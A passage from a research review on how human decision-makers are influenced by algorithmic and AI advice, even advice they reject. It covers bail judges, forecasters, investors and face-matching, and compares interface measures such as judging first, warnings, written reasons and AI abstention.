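The Kentucky study measures how much judges relied on the recommendations. A judge who still required money bail from a moderate-risk defendant had overridden the recommendation, but the study cannot show whether seeing it changed the judge's view of that defendant.

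### How well judges override

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines overrides using data from 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release a defendant and 54% of recommendations to detain one.

Judges overrode more than half of an algorithm's recommendations to detain, but release rates still dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention. Judges also saw the score, so part of the drop may be a response to the higher score, but the recommendation itself probably had some effect.

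Angelova and colleagues tested whether overrides improved decisions by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them miss court or are arrested again. If only 14 of the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have done so, the judge's overrides made the decisions worse. Nobody knows how detained defendants would have behaved, but the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate this from similar defendants whom more lenient judges had released.

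By this measure, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random. On average, overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they seemed to make better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. How often a judge overrides the algorithm is therefore a poor measure of how well the judge oversees it.

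Bad overrides do not show, however, that rejected recommendations still influenced the judges. Most of these judges would have made fewer mistakes if they had followed the algorithm more closely, so any lingering influence from the recommendations they rejected could have improved their decisions. The judges usually decided before the hearing, using a report that displayed the recommendation, and nobody recorded what they would have decided without seeing the recommendation.

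### A randomized trial in Dane County

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, compared judges' decisions with and without a recommendation. At a defendant's first hearing, the judge chose between cash bail and release on a signed promise to return. An algorithm called the Public Safety Assessment scored the defendant's risk from age and criminal history, and a fixed formula converted the scores into a recommendation. The judge saw the scores and recommendation in about half of the cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyzed interim data from the trial, covering 1,891 first arrests.

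The judge's decisions differed from the algorithm's recommendations in slightly more than 30% of cases overall. Agreement was about 5.6 percentage points higher when the judge saw the recommendation, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.7 to 9.5 points. But the recommendations did not make the decisions significantly more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted a decision as wrong if the judge imposed cash bail on someone who would not have committed a new crime if released without it, or released someone without cash bail who then committed one.

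Following every recommendation would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's own decisions did. This is nearly the reverse of the result in the mid-Atlantic city, where most judges would have done better by overriding less. The two studies used different algorithms, judges and measures of error, and neither supports a general rule about whether judges should follow an algorithm's recommendations more closely.

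The trial still provides little evidence about the effects of rejected advice, because a choice between two options cannot show whether the judge still leaned toward the rejected one.

### When one judge decides both kinds of case

This randomized trial had an unusual weakness because only one judge took part, and that judge saw the algorithm's scores for even-numbered cases but not for odd-numbered ones. If seeing the scores changed how the judge handled the odd-numbered cases, those cases no longer show how the judge would have decided without the algorithm.

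Suppose the judge would impose cash bail in 30% of cases if the algorithm did not exist. Seeing scores makes the judge more cautious, so the rate rises to 40% in cases with scores. Some of that caution carries over to cases without scores, where the rate rises to 36%. The trial would find an effect of four percentage points, although the true effect was ten. If all of the caution carried over, the trial would find no effect. The more an influence carries over to cases without scores, the more this kind of experiment underestimates it.

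If the judge learned something from the scores and applied it to every case, carryover could have hidden an improvement in accuracy in the same way. The 5.6-point difference in agreement shows that the judge treated the two sets of cases differently, but not how much each set influenced the judge's decisions in the other.

Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, examine a related problem, which is that the share of cases with scores may affect how seriously a judge takes them. They suggest that people prefer a consistent routine, so a judge who sees scores only some of the time may largely ignore them. In their "treatment exposure" model, a judge's responsiveness is the chance that the judge will follow a recommendation that differs from the judge's own decision. In words,

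responsiveness in the next case = baseline + an adjustment based on the share of earlier cases with scores

In symbols, for a judge who has decided i cases,

J(i+1) = b + f((Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Zᵢ) / i)

where J is the responsiveness, b is the baseline, and each Z is 1 if the judge saw a score in that case and 0 otherwise. The function f determines how strongly past exposure matters. In the simplest version, it multiplies the share by a constant, a.

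Suppose b = 0.3 and a = 0.4. If five of a judge's first ten cases had scores, the share is 0.5 and the judge's responsiveness is 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5. If all ten had scores, it would be 0.3 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7. Suppose also that in 20 of every 100 cases, the algorithm recommends cash bail when the judge would not have imposed it, and that it agrees with the judge in the other 80. In a trial that shows scores in half of the cases, the judge would follow half of those recommendations when shown them, so the scores would appear to raise the use of cash bail by 10 percentage points. If the county then introduced scores for every case, the judge would follow 70% of those recommendations, and the actual increase would be 14 points.

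Raji and Liu derive a general formula for the gap, a × ρ / 2, where ρ is the average difference between the recommended decision and the judge's own. Here the gap is 0.4 × 0.2 / 2 = 0.04, or four percentage points. They also describe a version in which the judge follows every recommendation when the share of cases with scores exceeds a threshold, and none below it. If the threshold were 60%, a trial that showed scores in half of the cases would eventually find no effect, even though the judge would follow every recommendation if scores were shown in all cases.

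A trial that provides scores in only half of the cases could also exaggerate the effect of introducing them everywhere. This would happen if a judge had a limited capacity to act on warnings and responded less as the number of high-risk predictions grew.

In their equations, Raji and Liu assume that the judge decides cases that have no scores exactly as before. They mention in passing that a judge might infer patterns from the scores and apply them elsewhere, but they do not model this. Their formal results therefore concern changes in reliance, while the 36% in the earlier example is carryover, though both could occur in the same trial.

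Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes that cases don't influence one another. They used only first arrests to make this more credible, and they cite an earlier test that found no significant influence. This restriction makes it less likely that the judge had already seen a score for the same person, but it doesn't prevent the judge from learning general habits. Raji and Liu argue that the test couldn't have detected the effect in their model. The test shuffled the order of cases with and without scores but kept the overall share of cases with scores the same. After a few hundred cases, that share is close to one-half in any order, so the judge's responsiveness hardly varies.

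Direct evidence of either effect in Dane County is lacking. Raji and Liu reused data from the trial to simulate other designs, and the estimated effect in one group of defendants changed by up to a factor of ten. But those simulations assume that their model of the judge is correct. There is evidence, however, that bail decisions can influence one another. Angelova and colleagues found that after hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime, the weaker judges became much more likely to detain other defendants with low risk scores.

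Raji and Liu recommend assigning scores by judge instead of by case, so that some judges always see them and others never do. This would require many judges, since a difference between only two might reflect temperament. An easier check would be to record the judge's decisions for several months before the trial. If decisions in cases without scores changed after the trial began, that would suggest carryover, provided nothing else had changed.

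The Kentucky study relies on a similar assumption, because Albright used high-risk cases as the comparison. If the new recommendation also made judges more lenient toward high-risk defendants, the study would understate the recommendation's effect. If high-risk defendants began to look worse to judges because only they lacked a recommendation for leniency, the study would overstate it.

### What court records could reveal

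Courts record some decisions as numbers rather than as a choice between two options. A judge who rejects a recommendation to release someone without money bail still has to set an amount, and a judge who rejects a recommended sentence still chooses a number of months. These figures could show whether judges moved partway toward the advice they rejected.

The selection problem would remain. After a new recommendation against money bail, judges would probably stop requiring it in the least serious cases, where the amounts had been lowest. That would raise the average amount in the remaining cases, which could hide a reduction the recommendation caused even where judges rejected it.

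Researchers could reduce this problem by asking judges to write down a provisional decision before seeing the recommendation, as in experiments with laypeople.

Court data are more promising for studying what happens when a recommendation disappears. Albright cites a 2024 study by Hausman of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, whose officers decide whether to release people from detention. After the agency removed release recommendations from its software, release rates fell by 50%. If the old recommendations had formed a lasting habit in officers, the drop should have been smaller. But the agency changed the software's risk predictions at the same time, so the new predictions may have caused part of the drop.

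## Evidence from forecasters and investors

Forecasters give numbers, so researchers can see even a small shift toward rejected advice and later use the outcome to check whether the shift made the forecast better or worse. They can rarely do either with court records.

Forecasters often grade probabilities with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, and lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster would have put the chance of a strike at 20%, but she sees an AI's forecast of 60%, dismisses it and says 26%. Her score worsens from 0.04 to about 0.07 if there is no strike, and improves from 0.64 to about 0.55 if there is one. Over many such forecasts, the shift helps her if strikes happen more than 23% of the time, halfway between 20% and 26%. If the true chance is 25%, the AI's forecast was much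 worse than hers, but moving slightly toward it made her more accurate.

### Guessing ages from photographs

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, measured beliefs in this way before and after AI advice. (A DGP, or data-generating process, is whatever produces the advice.) They showed 377 people in the United States 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person pictured was over 21. The AI's advice was then either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answer. A bonus depended on one answer, chosen at random from those given before and after the advice, so participants had reason to take both seriously.

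Participants left their answer unchanged in 78.6% of cases, and 32 of them never changed an answer. Often they had little to revise, because the AI's answer matched theirs. The average answer changed substantially when the AI's answer contradicted a strong belief. Among participants who had put the chance of "Over 21" at 10% or less, the average rose from 2.5% to 31.8% when the AI answered "Over 21". Among those who had put it at 90% or more, the average fell from 97.6% to 77.6% when the AI answered "Under 21". Answers closer to 50% moved only about 8 points when the AI's answer contradicted them.

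Both averages stayed on the participants' original side of 50%, so a yes-or-no record would count the advice as rejected. But averages can also be misleading, because the first group's average would still have been about 32% if a third of its members had switched to 90% and the rest had not moved.

One of the models that Kovach and colleagues fitted to the data describes people who are influenced without being converted. It assumes that someone who disagrees with the AI moves part of the way to the nearest belief that is compatible with its recommendation, which is 50%:

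new belief = 0.44 × old belief + 0.56 × 50%

For an old belief of 2.5%, this rule gives 29.1%, close to the observed 31.8%. A person who followed it would never cross 50%, so she would reject every recommendation she disagreed with, but each one would still make her much less certain. The model captured 91% of the predictable variation in average answers, compared with 42% for a modified version of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. A more flexible version that lets some people cross 50% fitted slightly better. Kovach and colleagues caution that a good fit does not reveal the psychological process.

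Whether people changed their answers too much depends on how good their first answers were. The AI labeled 82.5% of the people who were over 21 as "Over 21", and 30% of those who were not. If a participant's first answer of 2.5% was well founded and the AI's mistakes were unrelated to hers, Bayes' rule would multiply her odds by 82.5/30, or 2.75, and raise her belief only to about 6.6%. But participants' first answers were on the right side of 50% just 61.8% of the time, so many of their near-certain answers were probably overconfident, and a larger change could have been justified.

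Overall, the advice helped, raising the share of answers on the right side of 50% to 66.2%. The AI alone reached 76.3%, so participants would have done even better by following it more. Telling half of them how accurate the AI was made little difference to how they updated their answers.

### After ignoring a recommendation

The same experiment provides rare evidence on whether rejecting one piece of advice affects how people treat the next. Kovach and colleagues found 3,122 cases in which the AI contradicted a participant's strong belief and the participant moved by five points or less. They included only people who had revised at least one earlier answer. On the next photograph, participants changed their answer in 10.7% of cases, compared with 22.0% at other times.

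This gap suggests that people become less open to advice after rejecting some, but it could also arise if nobody's openness changed. In a hypothetical example, two participants each judge 160 photographs. One revises 40% of her answers and the other revises 5%, regardless of what happened on the previous photograph. The first ignores two strong contradictions and the second ignores 18. Right after those 20 cases, they revise 8.5% of their answers on average, compared with about 23% otherwise. The rates differ only because the participant who rarely revises accounts for 18 of the 20 cases.

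When the researchers compared participants with themselves and controlled for the round, the recommendation and the strength of the belief, the gap shrank from 11.3 percentage points to 0.7 and was no longer statistically significant. Participants typically moved about 7 points toward the AI's next recommendation, and they moved 0.7 points less after they ignored advice, a statistically significant difference. The paper calls the evidence "only suggestive". If ignoring advice did reduce participants' reliance on the AI, the effect was small. Participants never learned the correct ages, which may matter because the students described earlier became warier of a bad assistant only when they saw the correct answers.

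### Savers and bank customers

For investors, the effects of advice depend partly on which AI they ask. In the pension experiment by Choi and colleagues, the two recommendations came from two OpenAI models, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, given the same instructions and the same information about the eleven products. GPT-4 Turbo recommended putting 60% of the money into high-risk products, and GPT-4o recommended 20%. Participants did not know which model had advised them, and on average their final portfolios remained well short of its recommendation. Still, those who saw the riskier portfolio ended with about 14 percentage points more in high-risk products than those who saw the other one.

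Each model's recommendations also varied. Choi and colleagues asked each one 100 times and used its most common answer, which GPT-4 Turbo gave 32 times and GPT-4o only 16 times. A saver's exposure to risk could therefore depend on which answer a model happened to give, although she thought she was deciding for herself. About 39% of the difference in expected return between the two recommendations carried over into final portfolios, as did 34% of the difference in volatility. The choice of recommendation had no detectable effect on return relative to risk, so one group took more risk for more expected return without investing more efficiently. A short explanation of the recommendation made no detectable difference.

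After making their final choice, 27% of participants said that their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the AI's, although this was true for only 3%. Those who were mistaken still moved about 14% of the way to the AI's portfolio, compared with 26% for everyone else. The advice still seems to have influenced people who thought it was worse than their own plan. But they may have given this opinion to justify their final choice, and some of the movement may have come from simply reconsidering.

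How closely people follow advice can also depend on who seems to be giving it. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), customers of a large German savings bank decided whether to invest in personal loans, received advice and then decided again. The advice came either from an AI or from a banker who had seen the AI's advice and had the final say. The bankers changed some of the advice but did not make it better or worse on average. Customers still followed the bankers' advice more closely than the AI's, especially for risky loans. In a follow-up online experiment, the difference seemed to come from emotional trust in the banker rather than a belief that the advice was better. Following the advice more closely made the customers better off, but the same trust would make poor advice more harmful.

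### Company forecasters who adjust a computer's numbers

Businesses were combining human and computer forecasts long before language models. In *Judgemental adjustment of initial forecasts* (1995), Lim and O'Connor studied how managers combine their own forecasts with statistical ones. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues report in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009) that supply-chain companies most commonly use software to produce a first forecast of demand, which planners then adjust, supposedly to allow for exceptional circumstances.

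Every adjustment counts as a rejection here, but it does not show what the planner would have forecast alone. Suppose the software predicts sales of 1,000 units. A planner who knows about a coming promotion writes 1,150, but would have written 1,300 if she had not seen the software's number. The company's records would show only the 150-unit adjustment.

The records can still show whether planners adjust too little or too much, because actual sales eventually arrive. Across many forecasts, a company can estimate b in

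actual sales − software's forecast = b × planner's adjustment

If b is above 1, planners tend to adjust in the right direction but not far enough, as they would if the software's number limited their adjustments. If b is below 1, they tend to adjust too far. In the example, sales of 1,240 would give a b of 1.6, and sales of 1,060 would give 0.4.

Fildes and colleagues found that upward adjustments were much less likely than downward ones to improve accuracy and more often went in the wrong direction, which they attribute to optimism. Planners who adjusted upward would often have done better by staying closer to the software's forecast. *Judgmental Adjustments to Demand Forecasts* reports that a considerable part of the error in final forecasts is systematic and predictable, and that correcting for it substantially improved accuracy. For example, if upward adjustments of 100 units are usually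 40 too high, the company can subtract 40.

People who make their own forecast first tend to give advice too little weight, as in other judge-advisor experiments. Choi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people combined their own forecasts with an algorithm's, but gave the algorithm's forecast nearly the same weight however informative it was. Lee, Woo and colleagues, in *When Can AI Reduce Individuals' Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy?* (2022), asked participants recruited from South Korean universities to estimate companies' credit ratings before and after seeing an AI's estimate. Participants were more likely to revise their answer when the AI's estimate differed widely from theirs, but their own first estimate remained a strong anchor, as a machine's estimate can also be. Giving them the company's rating from the previous year weakened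 the anchoring effect of their first estimate.

### Assistants designed to give poor advice

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment with language-model assistants in which 991 people forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead, including a stock index, the number of commercial flights and the dollar's value in rubles. One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo, which had been given instructions based on the habits of unusually accurate forecasters. A second group used the same model, instructed to be overconfident and to neglect how often similar events had happened. A control group had an older, weaker model instructed not to make forecasts.

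When asked directly, the poor assistant overestimated the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea by 471% and the number of new AI papers by 322%. Yet people who used it made smaller errors on average than the control group. The table gives average errors in standard deviations of the control group's errors on each question.

| Measure | Good assistant | Poor assistant | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
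| Individual error, all six questions | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Individual error, without the bitcoin question | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Error of the group's median, all six questions | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Error of the group's median, without the bitcoin question | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.15 |

The bitcoin question asked about the network's computing power. Many participants guessed far too low, possibly because they confused it with bitcoin's price, so the poor assistant's tendency to guess high happened to help. Schoenegger and colleagues decided to exclude the question only after seeing the data, so the results without it are tentative.

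Without that question, individual forecasts were still more accurate with the poor assistant than in the control group, but the median forecast was less accurate. In the control group, guesses that were much too high and much too low balanced out, so the median was close to the truth. The poor assistant apparently prevented some wild guesses but shifted many people's forecasts in the same wrong direction.

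The experiment had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether the poor assistant was better than none. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the benefit may have come from having to think through the question with a capable model, and not from the model's numbers. They also did not separate participants who rejected the assistant's forecasts from those who used them.

*Confirmation bias* (2025), a newer experiment that used factual questions instead of forecasts, suggests that people can partly tell good advice from bad. Participants moved toward a language model's guess, but moved less when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy did not detectably improve. When the guess was wrong, participants who also saw arguments did better than those who did not, so having more to examine may have helped them resist it.

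### When the pull helps and when it harms

A small pull toward rejected advice usually does little damage to a single forecaster's accuracy. If her errors and the adviser's are unrelated and she has no consistent bias, giving the advice any weight below twice the best weight makes her more accurate on average. If the adviser's typical error, including any bias, is three times hers, the best weight is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, so a pull below 20% helps. If the adviser's error is five times hers, the limit falls to about 8%, and a 15% pull of the kind described earlier would make her less accurate.

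When many people receive the same advice, it can make each person more accurate but their average less accurate. If ten forecasters make separate estimates that are typically off by 10 points in unrelated directions, their average is typically off by only 3.2 points, because many of the errors cancel. If the other nine then see the first person's estimate and move 30% of the way toward it, their typical error falls to 7.6 points, but the typical error of the group's average rises to 4.3 points. All nine could truthfully say that they had rejected the first estimate and that seeing it had improved their own.

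Forecasting platforms have a reason to keep forecasters from influencing one another. Metaculus, a website where thousands of people forecast public events, combines their answers into a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. According to its *FAQ*, individual biases generally balance out, provided the whole group is not biased in the same way. Metaculus once changed its rules to hide the median until ten different people had made predictions. Previously, one person could reveal it by predicting ten times. Hiding the median keeps the first few forecasts independent of the crowd, but not later ones.

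If forecasters all consult the same AI privately, their forecasts are not independent of it. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 past Metaculus questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since surpassed. The three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, since two forecasters who independently answer 50% on a yes-or-no question make identical errors. But with a correlation of 0.77, averaging three equally accurate models reduces the typical error by only about 8%, compared with 42% if their errors were uncorrelated.

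Spiro then looked for signs that such errors had spread to people, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Apart from their movement toward the true outcome, the crowd's forecasts had shifted about 2% of the way toward the models' answers, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect that small. Spiro also measured the crowd's new forecasts as early as February 2023, when most people had had little time to adopt the new tools, and compared them with answers from models that did not yet exist.

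Rejected advice that still influences a person's judgment tends to help her when the adviser is reasonably accurate and harm her when the advice is much worse than her own judgment. A group that shares an adviser can become less accurate even while each member becomes more accurate. Consulting several AI models would not make the members' judgments much more independent if the models make the same mistakes.

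## Experiments that change when and how advice is shown

An organization that uses AI advice can choose when people see it and what they must do before accepting or rejecting it. Telling people to ignore the advice may not work. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2018 study by Fysh and Bindemann in which people comparing faces took a computer's judgments into account even after being told to ignore them.

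A procedure could limit the harm from bad advice by reducing people's exposure to it, their reliance on it or its residual influence. Most experiments measure only reliance. A procedure that halves how often people accept bad advice may still do nothing to reduce its influence on those who reject it.

### Judging before seeing the advice

Some public agencies show an official the AI's assessment and then ask the official to confirm or change it. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested whether people do better if they judge before seeing the AI's assessment. In their first experiment, 150 Spanish participants read about three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that pointed toward either guilt or innocence. A fictitious AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It was right in the first two cases and wrong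 in the third.

Participants could rate the probability as high, medium or low. About half judged each case themselves, then saw the AI's rating and confirmed or changed it. The others confirmed or changed the AI's rating first, then gave their own judgment with the rating no longer on the screen.

In the case where the AI was wrong, 66% of the people who had not yet seen its rating judged correctly, compared with 37% of those who had. Seeing the wrong advice had a large effect, but judging first did not clearly protect the final decision. After the people who had judged first saw the rating, the share who were correct fell to 43%. In the other group, 34% were correct when they confirmed or changed the rating, and the difference between the groups' final decisions was not statistically significant.

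Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the wrong rating, so most of the damage happened among people who rejected it. Of the 74 people who judged first, 49 were right before they saw the rating and 32 were right afterwards, so at least 17 gave up a correct answer. Only ten people in this group ended with the AI's answer, so at least seven of the 17 must have moved to "medium", rejecting the AI's rating but still moving toward it. No group judged the case twice without the AI, so the experiment can't rule out that some of them changed their answer just from thinking again. Moving to "medium" may also have been sensible, since the AI had agreed with the witnesses twice before.

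The second experiment had 260 participants, nine cases and a scale from 0 to 100. The AI was wrong in three cases. When the witnesses pointed to innocence but the AI suggested guilt, people who had seen its rating put the probability of guilt at 28 on average, compared with 18 among people who had not. When the witnesses pointed to guilt but the AI suggested innocence, the averages were 71 with the rating and 80 without it. The rating was no longer on the screen, so its influence of about ten points lasted at least briefly after it disappeared. These averages include people who accepted the AI's rating.

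Judging first again did little to protect the final decision. After seeing the AI's ratings, about 30% of each group got all three of these cases right. But Agudo and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, on choosing food ingredients, in which people who decided before seeing wrong advice did better than people who saw the advice first, though it still had some influence on both groups.

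### When early advice helps

Seeing advice early can help when the advice is good and people would otherwise react too little to the evidence. Joaquin (2023), in *The Debiasing Effects of Algorithmic Advice*, asked 183 online workers to estimate startups' chances of success from ratings of their leadership, technology, market and competitors. Without advice, people's estimates were too close to the middle of the scale, too high for weak companies and too low for strong ones.

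Their average error was 20.7 percentage points. It was 18.6 points for people who saw an AI's estimate after making their own, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It was 12.7 points for people who saw the AI's estimate together with the company's ratings.

Joaquin told participants that the AI was 80% accurate, but its estimate was always exactly right, so anyone who copied it would have had a perfect score. The experiment therefore cannot show whether early advice helped people use the evidence better or only made them copy more. If people give more weight to advice they see early, the same procedure would do harm when the advice is wrong.

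However, early advice sometimes gets less weight. Joaquin describes experiments by Rader and colleagues (2015) in which people guessed ages from photographs. When the advice was close to what most people would have guessed, those who saw it first gave final estimates further from it than those who made their own estimate first. Rader and colleagues suggest that people who see a number first ask themselves whether the answer is higher or lower, and then move away from that number. When the advice was extreme, seeing it first led to final estimates closer to it.

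### Advice on request, or only after a disagreement

In three experiments by Kokje and colleagues, people decided whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from a real face-recognition model that was right for 92.5% of the pairs. In the first experiment, 80 participants saw the model's answer automatically for half of the pairs and had to request it for the other half.

When participants could choose whether to see the model's answer, they requested it for only 26.5% of the pairs. This kept most of the model's answers from influencing them, but it did not make them more accurate overall. They avoided some of the model's errors but also missed correct answers that would have helped.

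In the last experiment, 86 participants made some of their decisions alone and saw the model's answer only if it contradicted theirs. They could then change their decision. They kept their wrong answer 41% of the time when the model correctly contradicted them, and their right answer 84% of the time when it wrongly contradicted them. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying or withholding advice can reduce over-reliance, but that people also reject correct advice more often.

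The picture changes when each kind of mistake is counted as a share of all decisions.

| Mistake | Advice always shown | Advice shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a correct answer from the model | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Accepted a wrong answer from the model | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Made the same mistake as the model before seeing its answer | Not measured | 1.9% |

By this count, people rejected correct advice less often when they saw it only after a disagreement. But their final decisions matched the model's errors in 2.8% of cases instead of 2.1%, because nothing prompted a second look when a person and the model made the same mistake. Overall accuracy was about 93% with this procedure and 92% when advice was always shown, which was not a significant difference.

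Participants also knew that the model agreed with them whenever no answer appeared. This agreement could not change the decision they had just made, but it could have made them more confident in later ones. The experiment did not test this, and because its decisions were yes-or-no, it could not detect a partial shift toward rejected advice.

### Warnings that the AI may be wrong

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes three experiments in which Vicente and Matute added warnings to their earlier task with tissue samples. In that task, an AI consistently mislabeled one kind of sample before it was switched off. The third experiment, with 243 people, included a group that never had the AI's help. The table gives error rates for the kind of sample the AI mislabeled.

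| Group | First phase | Second phase, no AI for anyone |
|---|---|---|
| AI, with a warning | 32% | 15% |
| AI, without a warning | 35% | 24% |
| No AI in either phase | 4% | 6% |

The warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes barely helped while people were using the AI. Warned participants still made about eight times as many of these errors as people who worked alone.

The results after the AI was switched off are more encouraging but less certain. The unwarned group's error rate differed significantly from that of the group without AI, while the warned group's did not. However, the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so this experiment alone is weak evidence that the warning reduced carryover.

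The other two experiments support the same conclusion. In one, students who had read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong had a later error rate of 7%, compared with 19% for students who had read nothing about its accuracy. The rate was 13% for students who had read, equivalently, that 80% were correct. In the other experiment, the later error rate was roughly 14% with a general warning and 28% without it. Warnings probably reduce carryover, at least in a task where people can check the AI's answer against a simple rule. They had no detectable effect in the experiments with biased autocomplete, which had no such rule.

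Warnings did not detectably affect how people sorted the evenly split samples, which the AI had never labeled. In the third experiment, both groups that had used the AI put more of these samples in the category that the AI's errors favored than people who had worked alone did. The experiments did not separate people who had rejected the wrong labels from people who had accepted them.

### Written reasons

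Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tested a more demanding measure in a university data science course. Students wrote a short research proposal and received eight AI suggestions. The researchers had instructed the AI to make four of them flawed. One recommended a made-up or misapplied theory and cited sources that did not exist. About half of the 129 students in the main comparison had to write a reason for accepting or rejecting each suggestion, while the rest only had to choose.

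Students who had to give reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, while the other students accepted 65%. For sound suggestions, the rates were 86% and 81%, and the difference was not significant. Extra effort alone does not easily explain this pattern, because these students had to write a reason whether they accepted or rejected a suggestion.

The main drawback of written reasons was the time they took. Among students who did not accept every suggestion, the median time spent on the decisions was about five minutes with written reasons and two minutes without. Many of the reasons were shallow, such as "worth adding", and students still accepted two in five of the flawed suggestions.

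Requiring students to write reasons changed their reliance on the AI's suggestions, but Tao and colleagues did not test whether rejected suggestions still affected the students' thinking. In the anchoring studies that Yoon and Fong reviewed, paying full attention to a number seemed to make its influence last longer, and writing about a suggestion might do the same.

### An AI that sometimes gives no advice

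Developers can also design an AI to withhold advice in some cases, such as when it is likely to be wrong. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied how this affects people's response to the advice they do receive. In their experiment, 455 people made eight decisions about personal finance. They chose an option, usually saw an AI's recommendation, and could then change their choice.

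The AI gave one group no advice on two decisions, which the researchers picked at random from the middle four, and gave the other group advice on every decision. On the last two decisions, it advised both groups and always recommended an option the participant had not chosen.

The 115 people who rated their own financial skills most highly accepted 53% of these final recommendations if the AI had sometimes withheld advice, compared with 38% if it had not. Everyone else accepted 68% and 73% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that withholding advice spared confident people some of the effort of comparing the AI's views with their own. Another possible explanation is that the AI put confident people off by contradicting them unnecessarily. Where it gave one group no advice, it recommended a particular good option to the other group, even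 if they had already chosen an equally good one.

An AI that abstains gives people no advice in the cases it skips, but it can lead them to rely on it more in the rest. Suppose an AI skips 25 of 100 cases and people accept its advice in the other 75 at the rates found in the experiment. People who consider themselves experts would accept about 40 recommendations, compared with 38 if the AI had advised them every time. Other people would accept about 51 instead of 73. Abstention therefore does not cap or reset an adviser's influence. The recommendations were always sound, so the experiment cannot show whether people who consider themselves experts would also have accepted more bad advice.

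### Second opinions

Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, tested whether a second opinion helps people resist bad AI advice. In two experiments, with 428 and 516 people, participants judged whether movie reviews were positive or negative with help from an AI, and some also saw a second opinion on every review. Those who saw one accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers but rejected more of its right ones, and their accuracy did not change significantly. The results were similar whether the second opinion supposedly came from a person or from another AI.

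In a third experiment, with 336 people, participants could request a second opinion. Those who did so at least once accepted fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. Lu and colleagues compared these participants with similar people who could not request one, but people who ask for a second opinion may be more careful in ways the researchers could not measure.

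A second opinion changes how much people rely on advice by exposing them to more of it. The effects of two opposing recommendations could cancel out on average even if each recommendation distorted some individual judgments. This may have happened with the competing demands in the sentencing experiment with German law students.

### What a recorded first estimate protects

If the pathologist from the earlier example had entered her estimate of 22% before the software showed her the AI's 60%, an auditor could see that she had moved to 27% and ask her why. The record would also protect against faulty memory, since people who move toward advice often misremember their first answer.

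But the pathologist cannot estimate the share again as if she had never seen the 60%. Using her original 22% would not return her to her earlier state of mind, and it would discard anything useful she noticed on a second look. In Agudo and colleagues' experiments, people entered their own judgments just before seeing the AI's rating, and wrong ratings still made their final decisions worse. The AI's advice could also affect her first estimates in later cases.

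The hospital would have to hide the AI's estimate for a slide from the pathologist to keep it from influencing her judgment of that slide. A formula could then combine the two estimates. Kokje and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Phillips and colleagues in which combining the judgments of one professional face examiner and an algorithm gave perfect accuracy. But with such a formula, the pathologist no longer makes the final decision and cannot reject the AI's estimate. Agudo and colleagues propose that another person or a committee settle disagreements between the human and the AI. The pathologist would still judge the slide without seeing the AI's answer, but the person or committee settling the disagreement would see it.

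The table lists the main effect and cost of each measure.

| Measure | Main effect | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing advice | Preserves a record of the unaided judgment | Little protection for the final decision; may reduce the benefit of good advice |
| Advice on request | People saw advice in only about a quarter of cases | They missed some correct advice |
| Advice only after a disagreement | Acceptance of wrong advice fell from 2.1% to 0.9% of decisions | Mistakes shared with the AI went unnoticed |
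| Warning | Later errors without the AI were 15%, compared with 24% | Little protection while the AI was in use |
| Written reasons | Acceptance of flawed suggestions fell from 65% to 41% | Decisions took more than twice as long |
| Abstention | No exposure in skipped cases | Self-rated experts accepted more of the remaining advice |
| Second opinion on every case | People accepted fewer wrong answers | They rejected more right answers |

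## Information hazards, and what it would take to undo advice

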